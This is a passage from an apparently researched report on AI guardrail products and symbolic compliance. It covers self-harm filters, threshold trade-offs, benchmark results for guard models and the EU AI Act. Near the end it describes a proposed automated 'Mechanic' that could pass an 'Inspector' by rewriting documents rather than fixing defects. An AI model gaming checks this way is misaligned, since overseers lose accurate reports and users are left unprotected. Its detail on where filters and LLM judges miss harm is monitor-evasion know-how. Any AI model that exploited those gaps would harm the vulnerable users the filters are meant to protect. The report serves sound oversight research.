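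The managers' admissions are harder to explain away. Plants that had made almost no effort held the same certificate as plants that had rebuilt their routines around the standard, so customers could not tell them apart by the certificate alone.

### Recoupling

An organization can also adopt a policy for show, keep it apart from its daily work, and begin to enforce it years later. Sociologists call this recoupling. Encyclopedia.pub, an online reference work, describes it as the point at which "myths become incarnate", a reference to Meyer and Rowan's idea of formal structure as myth.

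The sociologist Tim Hallett documented a compliance policy changing how a school worked in a 2010 study based on two years of fieldwork at an urban elementary school. Like other American schools, it was officially committed to accountability, but its teachers had largely run their classrooms as they saw fit. Then a new principal began enforcing the official policy, and the teachers called what followed "turmoil". *Inhabited institutionalism* (2020), a summary of this line of research, says the policy looked rational on paper but took on an irrational meaning in the dealings between teachers and administrators.

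One school can't show how often recoupling happens or whether it usually does any good, but this case is evidence against the idea that an empty policy must stay empty. It also shows that people build working habits around an unenforced rule and may resist when someone starts to enforce it. Encyclopedia.pub adds that conflict can threaten the organization's legitimacy if its members think the new practice is ineffective or insincere.

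Something similar could happen at the counseling firm if a new head of operations found that it had promised review within an hour and hired the missing night reviewers. But if the filter flags every mention of a funeral, the reviewers will spend the night rushing through harmless messages, and they may miss a serious one or start approving everything unread.

### Conditions for a working structure

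The best evidence supports making a person or group responsible for the result. In the diversity study, the three programs that did this were the only ones followed by gains for more than one of the three groups in the table. Hallett's school is a similar but less happy example, where the policy had little effect in classrooms until the principal took it up.

Measured goals probably help too, though the evidence is less consistent. Kalev and colleagues cite Jonathan Leonard's study of 3,091 federal contractors, which found that hiring goals had positive effects even though almost no employer met them. But in their own data, affirmative action plans, which require written goals, had less effect than committees. Targets may achieve little unless people have the time and standing to pursue them.

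Outside surveillance mattered in both the factories and the workplaces. In the workplaces, change followed compliance reviews but not a contractor's legal status alone. None of these studies tested all three conditions together, so they don't show whether a strong regulator can make up for a firm in which no one is responsible, or the reverse.

Buying a guardrail product satisfies none of these conditions. The firm still has to put someone in charge of the filter and decide which number that person should try to improve, and someone outside the firm has to check.

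A diversity policy does nothing until a manager acts on it, but a filter set to block keeps blocking when nobody is watching. A guardrail product is therefore less likely than a written policy to have no effect at all. It is also easier to forget, because it appears to be doing its job.

Of the seven diversity programs, training is probably the closest parallel to guardrail products. An employer could buy it from outside specialists and run it without making anyone responsible for the result. If the parallel holds, a self-harm filter should protect users better in a firm where a named person reads the logs and has the authority to change the settings. This is a reasonable guess, but none of these studies looked at software.

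The findings will probably carry over imperfectly. Kalev and colleagues could measure results only because employers had been filing the same form with the government for decades, and an official comparing counseling apps has no such series of reports. Management systems also seem to take years to settle in, since the certified plants reported slightly more improvement for every year since certification. An app's operator may switch to a new language model several times in that period, and routines that suited the old model's mistakes may not suit the new one's.

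The difference in size may matter most, since the average workplace in the diversity study had about 700 employees and the counseling firm has a dozen. The firm can't form a committee from different departments or hire someone just to monitor the filter. At best, one named employee could look after the filter alongside other work. The closest arrangement Kalev and colleagues measured was the affirmative action plan, whose officer could have other duties. Its effects were smaller than those of full-time staff.

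## How a configurable guardrail works and what tests of it show

Whoever maintains the counseling app's filter has to choose its settings, and those settings affect which users it misses. Tracing one message through the software shows where those choices are made.

### The path of one message

Suppose a user writes late at night, "I don't think I'll make it to my sister's wedding." She may have a scheduling conflict, or she may be thinking about suicide.

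The message goes through the input check before the chatbot answers. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, reads the message and scores it for self-harm, say 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. That score does not necessarily mean a 40 percent chance of danger. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators and found that the confidence of all six was higher than their accuracy justified.

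The software then compares the score with a threshold the firm chose. At a threshold of 0.3 it flags the message, and at 0.6 it lets the same message through.

When the software flags a message, it takes whatever action the firm has chosen. Blocking the message and showing an error is probably the worst choice for a counseling app. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a more useful response in Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. When Ash's filter confirms a suicide risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a human. The conversation continues, and the software monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

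An output check also scores the chatbot's reply. It can catch a reply that encourages self-harm, but probably not a cheerful one about wedding travel, because nothing in those words is harmful. The output check is therefore unlikely to make up for a hint that the input check missed.

Finally, the software writes a log entry. Koch suggests judging such records by whether an outsider can later tell which rule applied, whether the guardrail ran, and which person or service was responsible for the decision. The entry for the wedding message might contain a score of 0.4, a threshold of 0.6 and the result "allowed". That entry would pass Koch's test, but it would not show that the user was in danger. To count the cases a filter misses, someone has to read conversations it let through.

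### Four kinds of check

The simplest check is a keyword rule, which flags any message that contains a listed word. Keyword rules are fast, cheap to run and easy to predict. But a rule for the word "suicide" flags a message from a user grieving a brother's suicide and misses the message about the wedding, which doesn't contain the word.

A trained classifier learns from labeled examples, so it can recognize a threat that contains no listed word. It is weaker on harms outside its training. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, covers four types of harm. Hu found that it missed most of the harmful items in a test set that covered fourteen types.

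A firm can also use a language model as a judge, giving it a written policy and asking whether a message breaks it. A judge can take context into account, but it is slower and costs more, and small changes in the question can affect its answers. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the model switched from mostly making one kind of error to mostly making the other in 4 of 12 trials. Judges also make mistakes that a person would find odd. Two of the models in Hu's test flagged someone's harmless account of coming out to their parents, and another did not flag the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools".

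Products often combine these methods. Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained as a classifier. Ash's filter has a fast first stage that flags anything possibly relevant, and a slower language model that then removes the false alarms.

The fourth kind of check covers what an AI agent is about to do. In Koch's purchasing example, the software can compare a vendor's number with an approved list before the agent places an order. Such checks are much harder when the danger builds over several steps.

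The firm decides which of these checks to run and how much of the conversation each one reads. A check that reads only the latest message can't connect the wedding with something the user wrote an hour earlier.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the counseling app has grown to 100,000 conversations a day, and 100 of them show a risk of self-harm. These numbers and the error rates that follow are invented.

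At a strict setting, the filter misses 10 of the 100 risky conversations (a 10 percent miss rate) and wrongly flags about 2,000 of the 99,900 harmless ones (a 2 percent false alarm rate). At a looser setting, the miss rate rises to 40 percent and the false alarm rate falls to 0.2 percent.

| Each day | Strict setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Risky conversations caught | 90 | 60 |
| Risky conversations missed | 10 | 40 |
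| Harmless conversations flagged | about 2,000 | about 200 |
| Share of flags that are real | 4% | 23% |

At the strict setting, one flag in 23 marks a risky conversation, even though the false alarm rate is only 2 percent, because harmless conversations outnumber risky ones by about a thousand to one.

The better setting depends on what happens after a flag. If an employee spends two minutes on each flagged conversation, the strict setting creates about 70 hours of work a day, which is too much for a firm with a dozen employees, and the looser one creates about nine. But if a flag only displays a crisis line number, 2,000 unnecessary banners do little harm, and the strict setting is clearly better.

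Moving from the looser setting to the strict one catches 30 more people a day and adds about 1,800 false alarms, or 60 for each extra person. Hu expresses this trade-off as a formula for the cost of a filter's errors:

cost = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of cases that are harmful, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the example, π is 0.001, and the strict setting is better when λ is above 60. The software can't supply λ, so someone at the firm has to decide how much worse it is to miss a person at risk than to raise a false alarm.

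This decision can end up depending on how much staff time is available. To audit Ash, Stamatis and colleagues had a language model judge each conversation four times. Clinicians reviewed the September 2025 conversations that the model had flagged at least once and the live filter had not flagged. For December, the researchers required three flags out of four, because the earlier rule had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with. They changed only the audit, but a firm that has to review its live filter's flags faces the same pressure.

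Over a year, the counseling app's looser setting would miss almost 11,000 more conversations with people at risk than the stricter one, but a feature list would describe both settings as "self-harm filter: enabled".

### How real filters handle a crisis

Real products differ at least as much as the two invented settings. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, sent 1,800 simulated messages to three filters. Half described a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or neglect, and half were ordinary health messages about things like appointments and bills. OpenAI and NVIDIA made two of the filters for general use, and Verily, a health technology company, made the third for mental health crises. The last column of the table is a projection for a service where 1 percent of messages describe a crisis.

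| Filter | Crises caught | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 42% | 0.1% | 81% |
| NVIDIA | 76% | 24% | 3% |
| Verily | 99% | 0.8% | 56% |

Verily funded the study, employed most of its authors and created the test messages, so its filter had an advantage. OpenAI and NVIDIA also don't claim that their general filters cover every kind of crisis in the test. On messages about suicide, which both filters do cover, OpenAI's caught 68 percent and NVIDIA's caught 76 percent. They still missed many, even though about nine in ten of the crisis messages stated the danger outright. Messages that only hint at it would presumably be harder to catch.

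The results also depended heavily on the test. Nelson and colleagues tried the same filters on 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's filter caught 88 percent of the crises, up from 42 percent in the earlier test, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.1 to 10 percent. A salesperson or a critic could truthfully quote whichever detection rate supported their case.

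### Why a single score can mislead

Researchers often combine the two kinds of error in one number, called F1. It uses recall, the share of harmful cases that the filter catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and a filter needs both high precision and high recall to score well.

At the counseling app, the strict setting has a recall of 0.90, a precision of 0.04 and an F1 of 0.08. The looser setting has a recall of 0.60, a precision of 0.23 and an F1 of 0.33. The looser setting has the better F1 even though it misses four times as many people at risk.

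If the firm tested the same two settings on 100 risky and 100 harmless conversations, the ranking would reverse, with the strict setting scoring 0.94 and the looser one 0.75. Researchers often use balanced sets like this because a filter can't do well on them just by flagging everything or nothing. But an F1 score from a balanced set is a poor guide to how many false alarms a filter will produce where crises are rare.

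Hu's results show that an overall score can hide whether a model mostly raises false alarms or misses harmful items. The test combined seven existing sets of English text, with about 200 items from each, split roughly equally between harmful and harmless. One general-purpose model from Meta's Llama family flagged 85 percent of the harmless items and missed 8 percent of the harmful ones. Another model, OLMo, flagged only 10 percent of the harmless items but missed 54 percent of the harmful ones. Hu also tested four dedicated guard models. All four raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent.

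Some guards do better. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 of them and found that some blocked much safe content while others let too much harm through. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better-balanced models, missed 9.6 percent of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.1 percent of safe ones. That is a respectable test result, but the same false alarm rate would give the counseling app about 9,100 false alarms a day.

### A test based on laws and policies

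Most test sets use categories of harm that researchers chose themselves. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses rules from more than 150 official documents, including laws, professional guidance and companies' rules of conduct. A language model extracted over 1,000 specific rules from these documents. Other language models then wrote messages that broke each rule, and changed each message slightly to make a harmless counterpart. The test set has more than 100,000 examples across eight fields, such as finance, education and social media.

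One part of the set comes from the EU AI Act. It has 27 categories and 88 rules, with 2,700 single requests and 2,700 conversations. Some categories concern practices the act bans, such as manipulating vulnerable groups. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails in their default configurations. The table gives average results on the AI Act part for six of them.

| Guardrail | F1 | Violations caught |
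|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 0.679 | 79% |
| LLM Guard, running on GPT-4o | 0.508 | 58% |
| LlamaGuard 2 (Meta) | 0.478 | 53% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 0.283 | 27% |
| LlamaGuard 4 (Meta) | 0.053 | 4% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.025 | 1% |

IBM's model had the highest F1 score of the 19, but it barely beat the 0.667 that a filter would get by flagging every message. About half of the examples are harmless, so that filter would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

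The low scores mostly reflect a mismatch between the products' built-in categories and the subjects of the AI Act. Microsoft's text filter looks for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and a request to sort people by their biometric data contains none of these. Amazon's product scored 0.283 on the AI Act but 0.802 on cybersecurity. A customer who described the forbidden practices in Amazon's custom topics might have had much better results, but the test used default configurations and so didn't measure the difference. Vendors have also had more than a year since the test to update their products.

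Updates don't always help, however. Meta's LlamaGuard improved on rules for Instagram, from an average F1 of 0.294 in its first version to 0.605 in its fourth, but its score on the AI Act fell from 0.478 in the second version to 0.053 in the fourth. A firm that upgraded from the second version to the fourth would have lost most of its protection on the AI Act set.

A vendor can also offer different versions of a product at the same time. NVIDIA's Aegis guardrail comes in a "Permissive" and a "Defensive" version. On the education rules, the permissive version caught 30 percent of violations and the defensive version caught 55 percent.

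Even a perfect score on the AI Act set would not show that a company obeys the act. The set tests whether a filter recognizes text about forbidden practices, but the act also requires companies to do things that no message filter can do, such as manage risks. The test is better evidence that a company can't assume a guardrail on its default settings will recognize what the act forbids.

### When the danger lies in earlier steps

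AI agents can break a rule without writing anything that looks harmful. For example, a shop might ask its agent to publish a product update. Publishing is routine, but it breaks company policy if nobody has given the required approval. Checking only the publish command won't show whether anyone approved the update.

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests cases like this. It consists mainly of 100 office tasks in which the last action looks routine and breaks policy only because of something earlier in the work. Each is paired with a harmless task that ends in the same action. The test also includes simpler cases where the problem is easy to see. The researchers measured how often the outcome of a task broke policy. They also used a stricter measure, residual risk, which is the share of risky tasks in which a violation remained after the guardrail had run.

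| Guardrail | Outcomes that broke policy | Residual risk | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60% | 85% | 99% |
| Keyword rules | 42% | 78% | 98% |
| Language model as judge | 7% | 32% | 96% |
| GuardAgent | 3% | 20% | 94% |

Even keyword rules halved the rate of bad outcomes, and GuardAgent, which reasons about the agent's whole series of steps, almost eliminated them. The agents still finished nearly all their tasks. Koch also cites *ToolSafe*, a study in which checks at each step reduced agents' harmful actions under attack by 65 percent on average and helped them complete about 10 percent more of their legitimate tasks.

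Residual risk looks worse because it includes violations that have not yet done damage, such as an unsent marketing draft that contains confidential prices. In the 100 core cases, keyword rules left every violation in place, and GuardAgent left 39 percent. A language model recognized 9 percent of these violations when Cong and colleagues gave it only the final action, and 96 percent when they had it work out the state of the whole task first.

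The researchers designed the core cases to look harmless at the end, so the results don't show how common such cases are in ordinary work. They also used a language model to measure residual risk, although its verdicts closely matched those of two human annotators.

An audit of a real company's marketing agent suggests that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Over four weeks, 8 percent of outcomes broke policy, but residual risk was 61 percent, so a manager who saw only the first figure might be wrongly reassured. The deeper check cost less than a third of a cent per action and typically took under half a second, so a company could run it at least on its most important actions.

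### Languages other than English

Many tests use only English, which can overstate how well a filter works in other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested guard models on African languages and found that every family of models scored highest in English. It calls English results a "deceptive ceiling". According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), research from 2024 found that people using languages with little training data were about three times as likely to get harmful content from a language model, even when they weren't trying to.

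Newer guard models reportedly cover many more languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* mentions one with a reported 17 languages and another with a reported 119, but notes that much of their training data is machine-translated from English. A translated example may not contain the words that a native speaker would use to hint at suicide.

Some recent systems show only a small gap between languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard model for English and ten Indian languages. Its F1 on users' messages was 0.89 in English and only about 0.01 lower on average in the others. The chatbots themselves have also improved. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in languages such as Bengali and Swahili was within one percentage point of the rate in widely used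 languages.

If the counseling firm rents one of these models and adds a filter that works mainly in English, the chatbot may safely answer a user's message in Bengali while the filter misses it, and the firm's feature list would still mention the filter.

### A filter in everyday use

The audit of Ash is useful because it covers real users and assesses the chatbot and the filter separately. Stamatis and colleagues sampled 20,000 conversations. Their language model judge flagged 800 for possible suicide risk or self-harm, of which the live filter had already caught 456. Clinicians read the 344 that the filter had not caught and found that 80 involved a real risk. The chatbot had still given crisis resources in 77 of those 80.

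Clinicians did not review the 456 conversations that the filter caught. If all of them were real cases, the filter missed 80 of the 536 real cases that the judge flagged, or 15 percent. If some were false alarms, its miss rate was higher. One user referred to self-harm in a private shorthand that they had explained earlier. The filter missed it, but the chatbot understood and offered crisis resources.

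The filter responded to hundreds of conversations that an independent judge also considered risky. But the researchers did not compare Ash with and without its filter, so nobody knows how many of those users the chatbot would have helped without it. They measured whether crisis resources appeared, but did not follow users to see whether they became safer.

Clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random. Six involved a real risk, and Ash provided crisis resources in all six. From this, Stamatis and colleagues calculate that Ash probably fails to respond to a risk in less than 0.5 percent of all conversations. But only 1 percent of the conversations involved any risk, so Ash could fail half of the people who need help and still be within that limit. The larger audit suggests that it does much better. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the sample included only users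 who had agreed to share their data.

The counseling firm can't assume that its own chatbot would make up for a weak filter in the same way. Slingshot trained its model on records of psychotherapy, while the firm rents a general-purpose one. Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash's model and six general-purpose models, without filters or special instructions, on a campaign group's questions about suicide and self-harm. Ash's model gave harmful answers 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 8 to 44 percent for the others. Firms can lower those rates by giving a model careful instructions, but the same filter would probably still leave users of the counseling app less safe than users of Ash.

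### What installation proves

An inspector who learns that a firm has installed a guardrail, and that it blocks what it flags, can infer that the firm probably lets less harm through than it would without one. Even keyword rules made a large difference in Cong and colleagues' test.

An inspector can't tell from a guardrail product's name how many violations it will catch. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on two sets of violations, with a false alarm rate of 9 or 10 percent on each. It caught 85 percent of violations in a set the researchers chose but 54 percent in a test of AI agents, because its categories of harmful content only partly match the ways an agent can break a rule. The paper concludes that calling a product a "guardrail" adds nothing to its measured performance on the violations that matter to its user.

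For the counseling app, the inspector would need to know the product's version and settings, what happens after it flags a message, and its miss rate on messages like those the app's users write. The firm could report the miss rate only if someone had measured it, but it could look up the rest in an afternoon.

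## How legal duties are turned into product features

Laws require companies to manage risks or to keep a human in charge, but few specify a filter's version or threshold. Someone, perhaps a software vendor, a consultant or the company's own responsible AI staff, has to turn those duties into things an engineer can build and an employee can check. These people's choices can determine much of what a law requires in practice, as personnel managers' choices did for American employers.

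### Numbers, checklists and scores

In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) describe software that checks an AI system against the EU AI Act while developers train it. A compliance officer writes each duty as a measurement with a threshold and decides what happens if the system fails. Ugarte and colleagues tested the software on a credit-scoring model and a standard set of 1,000 German credit records. They turned the duty to look for bias into a set of ratios. For sex, the software divided one group's rate of favorable outcomes by the other's and required a result above 0.80. The data scored 0.818 and passed. For age, the data scored 0.286 against a threshold of 0.50, a failure that would have stopped the training in the software's strictest mode.

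The 0.80 threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule", a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, not from the AI Act, but here it helps decide whether European lending data are fair. The result also depends on what the software counts. A breakdown by sex in the same paper gives a ratio of 0.787, which would have fallen below the threshold. The format makes such choices visible because it has fields for the reason behind a threshold and for any consultation with the people affected. One of the paper's four authors works for Venturalítica, the company behind the tool.

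Other duties are turned into documents. Article 26 of the act, as published by the European Commission, requires organizations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Klarvo, a compliance software company, offers a free template, the *Article 26 Deployer Checklist*, which lists "Oversight role assignment, training records" as "evidence needed". Those records can show that the firm named someone and sent them on a course, but not that the person has the authority to stop the system or the time to watch it. Secure Privacy, another vendor, presents the same duties "translated into operational terms", but warns customers that the provider's instructions are "a compliance input, not a formality". Some companies don't even use a checklist. According to IAPP, teams point to an organizational chart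 and assume that it proves human oversight.

A legal duty can also become a score on a dashboard. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents a system in which language models rate a chatbot's answers from 0 to 1 on criteria such as transparency and data protection. The operator gives each criterion a weight, and the software adds up the weighted ratings. An answer that gets 0.9 for transparency and 0.4 for data protection scores 0.65 if the two count equally. Each criterion also has a minimum, so a good rating on one can't hide a failure on another.

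Dussert had four models, all small enough to run on a laptop, judge 49 annotated examples using checklists of yes-or-no questions. They agreed with the annotations 51.5 to 69.1 percent of the time, while a coin toss would agree about half the time. Changing the order of the questions reduced agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Larger models would presumably do better. In Dussert's design, disagreement between judges is a reason to ask a human. But a manager who sees only a score of "0.65" on a dashboard can't tell that the judges were close to guessing.

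Guardrail vendors make looser claims. Amazon and Microsoft both advertise their products as tools for "responsible AI", though Amazon's terms leave legal compliance to the customer. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026), which presents an academic guardrail for AI agents, states more plainly that its software "does not decide whether an organization is legally compliant". The software enforces the rules that the organization has chosen to write.

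### What a filter can do for the AI Act

The act's duties on risk management and human oversight apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. The counseling app may not be high-risk, since that depends on its purpose and how people use it. Suppose that it is, and that the firm has bought a filter and configured it well.

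The table covers the European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, and *Article 14*, on human oversight, as amended up to July 2026.

| Provision | Duty | What a filter can do |
|---|---|---|
| 9(1) | Set up, document and maintain a risk management system | Document: its settings and logs are part of the record |
| 9(2)(a) | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Nothing: the vendor chose the categories without knowing the app |
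| 9(2)(b) | Estimate the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse | Document: logs count the misuse it detects |
| 9(2)(c) | Evaluate other risks that appear after launch | Document: logs supply data, but not on what it misses |
| 9(2)(d) | Adopt targeted measures against the identified risks | Serve: a filter can be such a measure |
| 9(4) | Consider how the requirements and measures interact | Nothing |
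| 9(5) | Ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable | Serve in part: it reduces risk but can't judge what is acceptable |
| 9(6)–(8) | Test the system before launch against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Nothing: the filter is part of what the firm must test |
| 9(9) | Consider effects on under-18s and other vulnerable groups | Nothing, though the firm can choose stricter settings for them |
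| 14(1)–(3) | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Serve in part: it can flag cases for a person |
| 14(4)(a) | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits and monitor it | Serve in part: alerts help with monitoring |
| 14(4)(b) | Enable them to stay aware that they may trust it too much | Nothing |
| 14(4)(c) | Enable them to interpret its output correctly | Nothing |
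| 14(4)(d) | Enable them to override it or decide not to use it | Serve in part: it can hold an output until a person decides |
| 14(4)(e) | Enable them to stop it safely | Serve, if the product has a stop control |
| 14(5) | Have two competent people confirm certain biometric identifications | Serve in part: it can wait for two approvals but can't judge competence |

Article 9(5) also requires the firm to first eliminate or reduce risks through the design of the system, as far as technically feasible. Control measures come next, for risks it can't eliminate, followed by information and training. A purchased filter is usually a control measure, so before relying on one, the counseling firm should ask whether a different model, or an app that passes every crisis to a human, would remove more of the danger.

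In Article 9(8), "threshold" means a pass mark for the whole system, not the score at which a filter flags a message. For example, the firm might decide before testing that the app must respond properly to 99 percent of messages that hint at suicide. A firm can set its filter's threshold to 0.3 without choosing a pass mark for the system.

Some of the narrowing comes from the EU AI Act itself, because Article 9(3) covers only risks that a company can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If lonely users of an app gradually stop seeing friends because the app is always available, the company could argue that no design change would help and that the article doesn't apply.

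A filter may even make one duty harder to meet, because an employee who sees that the software has marked a conversation "allowed" may read it less carefully. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The legal study *Automation bias in the AI Act* concludes that the act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. At the counseling firm, the context might be a single tired reviewer with 200 flags to check.

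Whether to launch the app at all depends on the judgment required by Article 9(5), which no product setting makes. Article 27 requires some organizations to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms, and describe their arrangements for complaints. Under Recital 96, in the act's preamble, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain others such as banks and insurers. A private counseling app might therefore be exempt. Its filter would keep no record of the people it had failed to protect, and a user who received an error message instead of help would have nowhere to appeal.

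### Waldman on privacy law

Privacy law is an earlier case in which companies decided what vague duties required. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) summarizes how the legal scholar Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity to privacy law. Waldman argues that "legislative ambiguity and process-oriented rules" let corporate lawyers, consultants and compliance experts decide what the law means. For example, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows a company to process personal data only on one of six grounds. One is the company's "legitimate interests", which the law barely defines, so the company's own staff can argue for a definition that suits it.

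In Waldman's account, companies produce extensive documentation and keep privacy staff away from product decisions. Many of these employees care about privacy, but their work ends up serving the company's interest in collecting data. Regulators come to treat these structures as evidence of compliance, and judges may first mention them and later defer to them, as they did with grievance procedures. A privacy policy on a website shows little about how the company handles people's data.

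Software fits easily into this process. A program that drafts privacy notices and sends each new use of data to a reviewer can produce a complete file for every decision. The file would look the same even if the reviewer never refused anything.

Article 9 of the AI Act leaves similar room for interpretation, because it requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" without specifying how much risk is acceptable. Its requirement to test against a pass mark set in advance is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, because a firm can fail the test, whereas almost any firm can claim a legitimate interest.

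Privacy law has also changed what people inside companies care about. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) report in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* that privacy consistently came first in four surveys comparing priorities among people who work on AI. They attribute this to the strong influence of privacy regulation. The finding is consistent with Waldman's complaint that people who care about privacy have too little power to protect it.

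### Inside companies

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, developers often discovered biases by chance and discussed them informally. Since 2023, researchers have found more specialist staff, mandatory checklists and regular tests. Some companies count good documentation toward employees' performance targets.

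More than 120 of the studies report that companies put other AI work first. Some employees feared that their work was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise because they had too little time and money to do it well. In finance, hiring and healthcare, where laws on privacy and discrimination already applied, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. Startups had the most trouble finding resources.

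Fairness toolkits did not always help. Balayn and others found in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. Deng and colleagues found that existing tools concentrate on a model's outputs and neglect earlier choices, such as what problem the system should solve. Guardrail products have the same focus. Chatbot developers told researchers that they needed ways to assess whole conversations, which standard fairness toolkits largely lack.

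Deng and colleagues warn that symbolic compliance may already be emerging in responsible AI. Their evidence comes mostly from what employees told researchers, since 106 of the studies they reviewed used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Most of the studies predate the widespread use of generative AI or don't focus on it. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells a guardrail product, though this warning is unlikely to help sell it.

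Ahlawat and colleagues looked more closely at how such work affects products. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. These employees wanted tools that many teams could reuse. They built fairness measures into engineers' existing testing systems, and some made classifiers and blocklists, in effect in-house guardrails, available across their companies.

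Other teams could still ignore the tools' results. One scientist joined a major project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Product teams often preferred quick fixes. One company added a blocklist before public demonstrations, which broke some of its other systems. Another interviewee worried about filters that block words for particular identities, because they reduce the company's risk by erasing some groups from its product.

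The law was the ethics staff's strongest argument. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any disagreement among executives. But some teams then had to spend their time on compliance and neglect other work, such as giving users more control. An employee on one such team said it now did the right thing for the company, "not for the people who are actually going to be using these products". Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", a play on "minimum viable product", the most basic version a company can release. Ethics work survives if it reduces legal risk, improves the product or responds to a public crisis.

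Some companies did better. Where product teams had to pass a fixed review before release, senior leaders questioned data that looked cherry-picked and ethics staff could require changes. The researchers heard mainly from ethics staff and did not recruit from legal or policy teams, so product managers might describe the same disputes differently.

Frimpong (2026) suggests in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that more regulation could leave companies with less control over their AI. The paper offers no data to test this hypothesis. Frimpong proposes four ways it could happen: companies might divide authority among too many departments, create committees that can't stop anything, hand control to outside vendors, or become unable to act decisively.

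Loss of control to vendors is the problem most relevant to guardrail products. The counseling firm remains responsible for its app, but a vendor can update the classifier. A new version can be much worse at some tasks, as a newer version of LlamaGuard was on the AI Act, and a cloud vendor could switch to it without the firm noticing.

The interviews give less support to the idea that regulation itself weakens control, because legal requirements gave ethics staff their greatest influence over products. Frimpong could still be partly right if a law gives staff more influence over the problems it names but draws their attention away from the rest.

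### The case for automating compliance

Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that companies can't check everything by hand and so have to turn some legal duties into software. An AI system may combine dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, and may change before a human assessor finishes examining it. They also cite an estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of a system's total cost.

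Marino and Lane propose two programs that work together. The Inspector checks the AI system for violations. If it finds one, the Mechanic tries to repair it, for example by removing errors from the training data or retraining the model. The Inspector then checks again, and the loop continues until it finds no violations. They worry most about the Inspector wrongly finding a system compliant, because the Mechanic would then leave a real defect in place and people could get hurt.

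In Marino and Lane's blueprint, the Mechanic can change a system's documentation as well as its code, data and models. If the Inspector relies on documents, the easiest repair may be to rewrite them, and the two programs could produce symbolic compliance without any human involvement. The design reduces this danger by requiring complete and current information about the system itself, with ways to verify what outsiders supply. Marino and Lane also suggest that an independent auditor or a regulator could run the Inspector. But they want the Mechanic's changes to go live without human testing, because waiting for a person would slow the process.

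Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, expects AI to reduce the cost of compliance almost to zero for both small and large firms. Ohm's definition of that cost covers work such as interpreting rules, assessing risks and writing reports, but excludes changing what a company does. AI could therefore write the counseling firm's risk assessment for almost nothing, but the firm would still have to pay someone to review conversations at night. Ohm also accepts that software can't fully automate duties to consult users or have a board examine a decision.

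A thorough risk assessment used to show at least that someone had spent weeks on it. If a language model can write one in minutes, an official can infer less about the effort behind it.

But when automation makes a task easier, courts and regulators can also require more. Ohm describes a German case about LAION, a nonprofit that compiled a list of links to billions of online images. Copyright owners could opt out of some automated copying if they did so in a "machine readable" way. Some had only included a ban in ordinary language in their websites' terms of service. The Hamburg court accepted such a ban as machine readable because current AI can find and interpret it. A regulator could reason similarly about filters and expect even a small firm to test one on thousands of messages, because software can now write and send them.

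Automatic rules are also useful while a system is running, as long as nobody treats them as proof of compliance. VeriWeave checks each action that an AI agent proposes. A ban always overrides a permission, and the software sends unfamiliar actions to a human. For example, it can block an agent from releasing new software until someone supplies an approved change request. In 60,000 artificial test cases, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues found that it never allowed an action it should have stopped.

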